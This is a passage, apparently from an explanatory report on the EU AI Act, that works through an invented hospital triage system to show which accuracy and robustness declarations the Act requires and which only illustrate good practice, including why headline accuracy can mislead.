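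The 2026 amendment makes it likely that a combined standard for medical devices will arrive after the general ones. According to its preamble, the Commission should request further standards for products that have to comply with both the AI Act and their own safety rules, and these are supposed to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal.

### A declaration for a hospital triage system

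Suppose a company sells a triage system for emergency departments. A nurse enters the patient's age and six vital signs, and the system flags patients who are likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The company trained it on visits to four hospitals and tested it on 40,000 visits to two others, which did not use the system at the time. Of those patients, 800 died or needed intensive care. The system flagged 4,000 patients, including 720 of the 800.

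The next table shows what the company could declare. The system and all its figures are invented. The last column shows which entries the law requires and which only illustrate good practice.

| Part | Declaration | Required by law or illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and level | Recall 90%, precision 18% | Article 15 requires relevant metrics and their levels. The choice of these two is an illustration. |
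| Split | Trained on four hospitals, 2019 to 2024. Tested on two others, 2025, with recall of 93% and 85%. | The technical documentation must describe the test data. Holding out whole hospitals, and telling users about it, is an illustration. |
| Perturbations | All readings varied at random within the devices' stated error: the flag changed in 1.4% of visits. One vital sign missing: recall fell to 88%. | Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to state the level of robustness. The choice of changes is an illustration. |
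| Extreme inputs | Systolic pressure below 70: flagged all 60 patients whom doctors judged to need immediate care. Temperature below 32 °C: missed two of nine. | Illustration. The Act does not prescribe a test with extreme inputs. |
| Tolerances, set before the tests | Flag changes in at most 2% of visits. Recall falls by at most 3 points. For each extreme group, the 95% upper limit on the share missed is below 5%. | Article 9 requires thresholds set in advance. The values are an illustration. |
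| Operating range | Adults with at least five of the six vital signs and a temperature of 32 °C or more. For anyone else, the system gives no estimate and asks the nurse to triage by hand. | Article 13 requires known circumstances that can affect accuracy or robustness. The exact limits are an illustration. |

The split affects the declared accuracy most. If ten-fold cross-validation on the four training hospitals had given a recall of 95 percent, the wording of Article 15 would not have stopped the company from declaring that figure. With 800 critical patients, chance error puts recall between about 88 and 92 percent for the two test hospitals combined. Their results differ by 8 points, more than three standard errors, so recall at a third hospital could well fall outside that range.

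The software missed none of the 60 patients with very low blood pressure, so the upper limit on the share missed is 4.9 percent, just inside the tolerance. Very cold patients are so rare that even if the software had flagged all nine correctly, the upper limit would have been 28 percent. The company therefore excludes them and relies on a fail-safe, which paragraph 4 expressly allows.

The company could instead publish only the system's accuracy, 91.6 percent. That figure is correct, but a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 98 percent. An authority could object that the share of correct answers is not a "relevant" metric for triage, but the Act doesn't list the relevant metrics. A standard for emergency departments could require companies to report recall, but a general standard could at most require them to justify their choice of metric and to report how a program that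 flags nobody would have scored.
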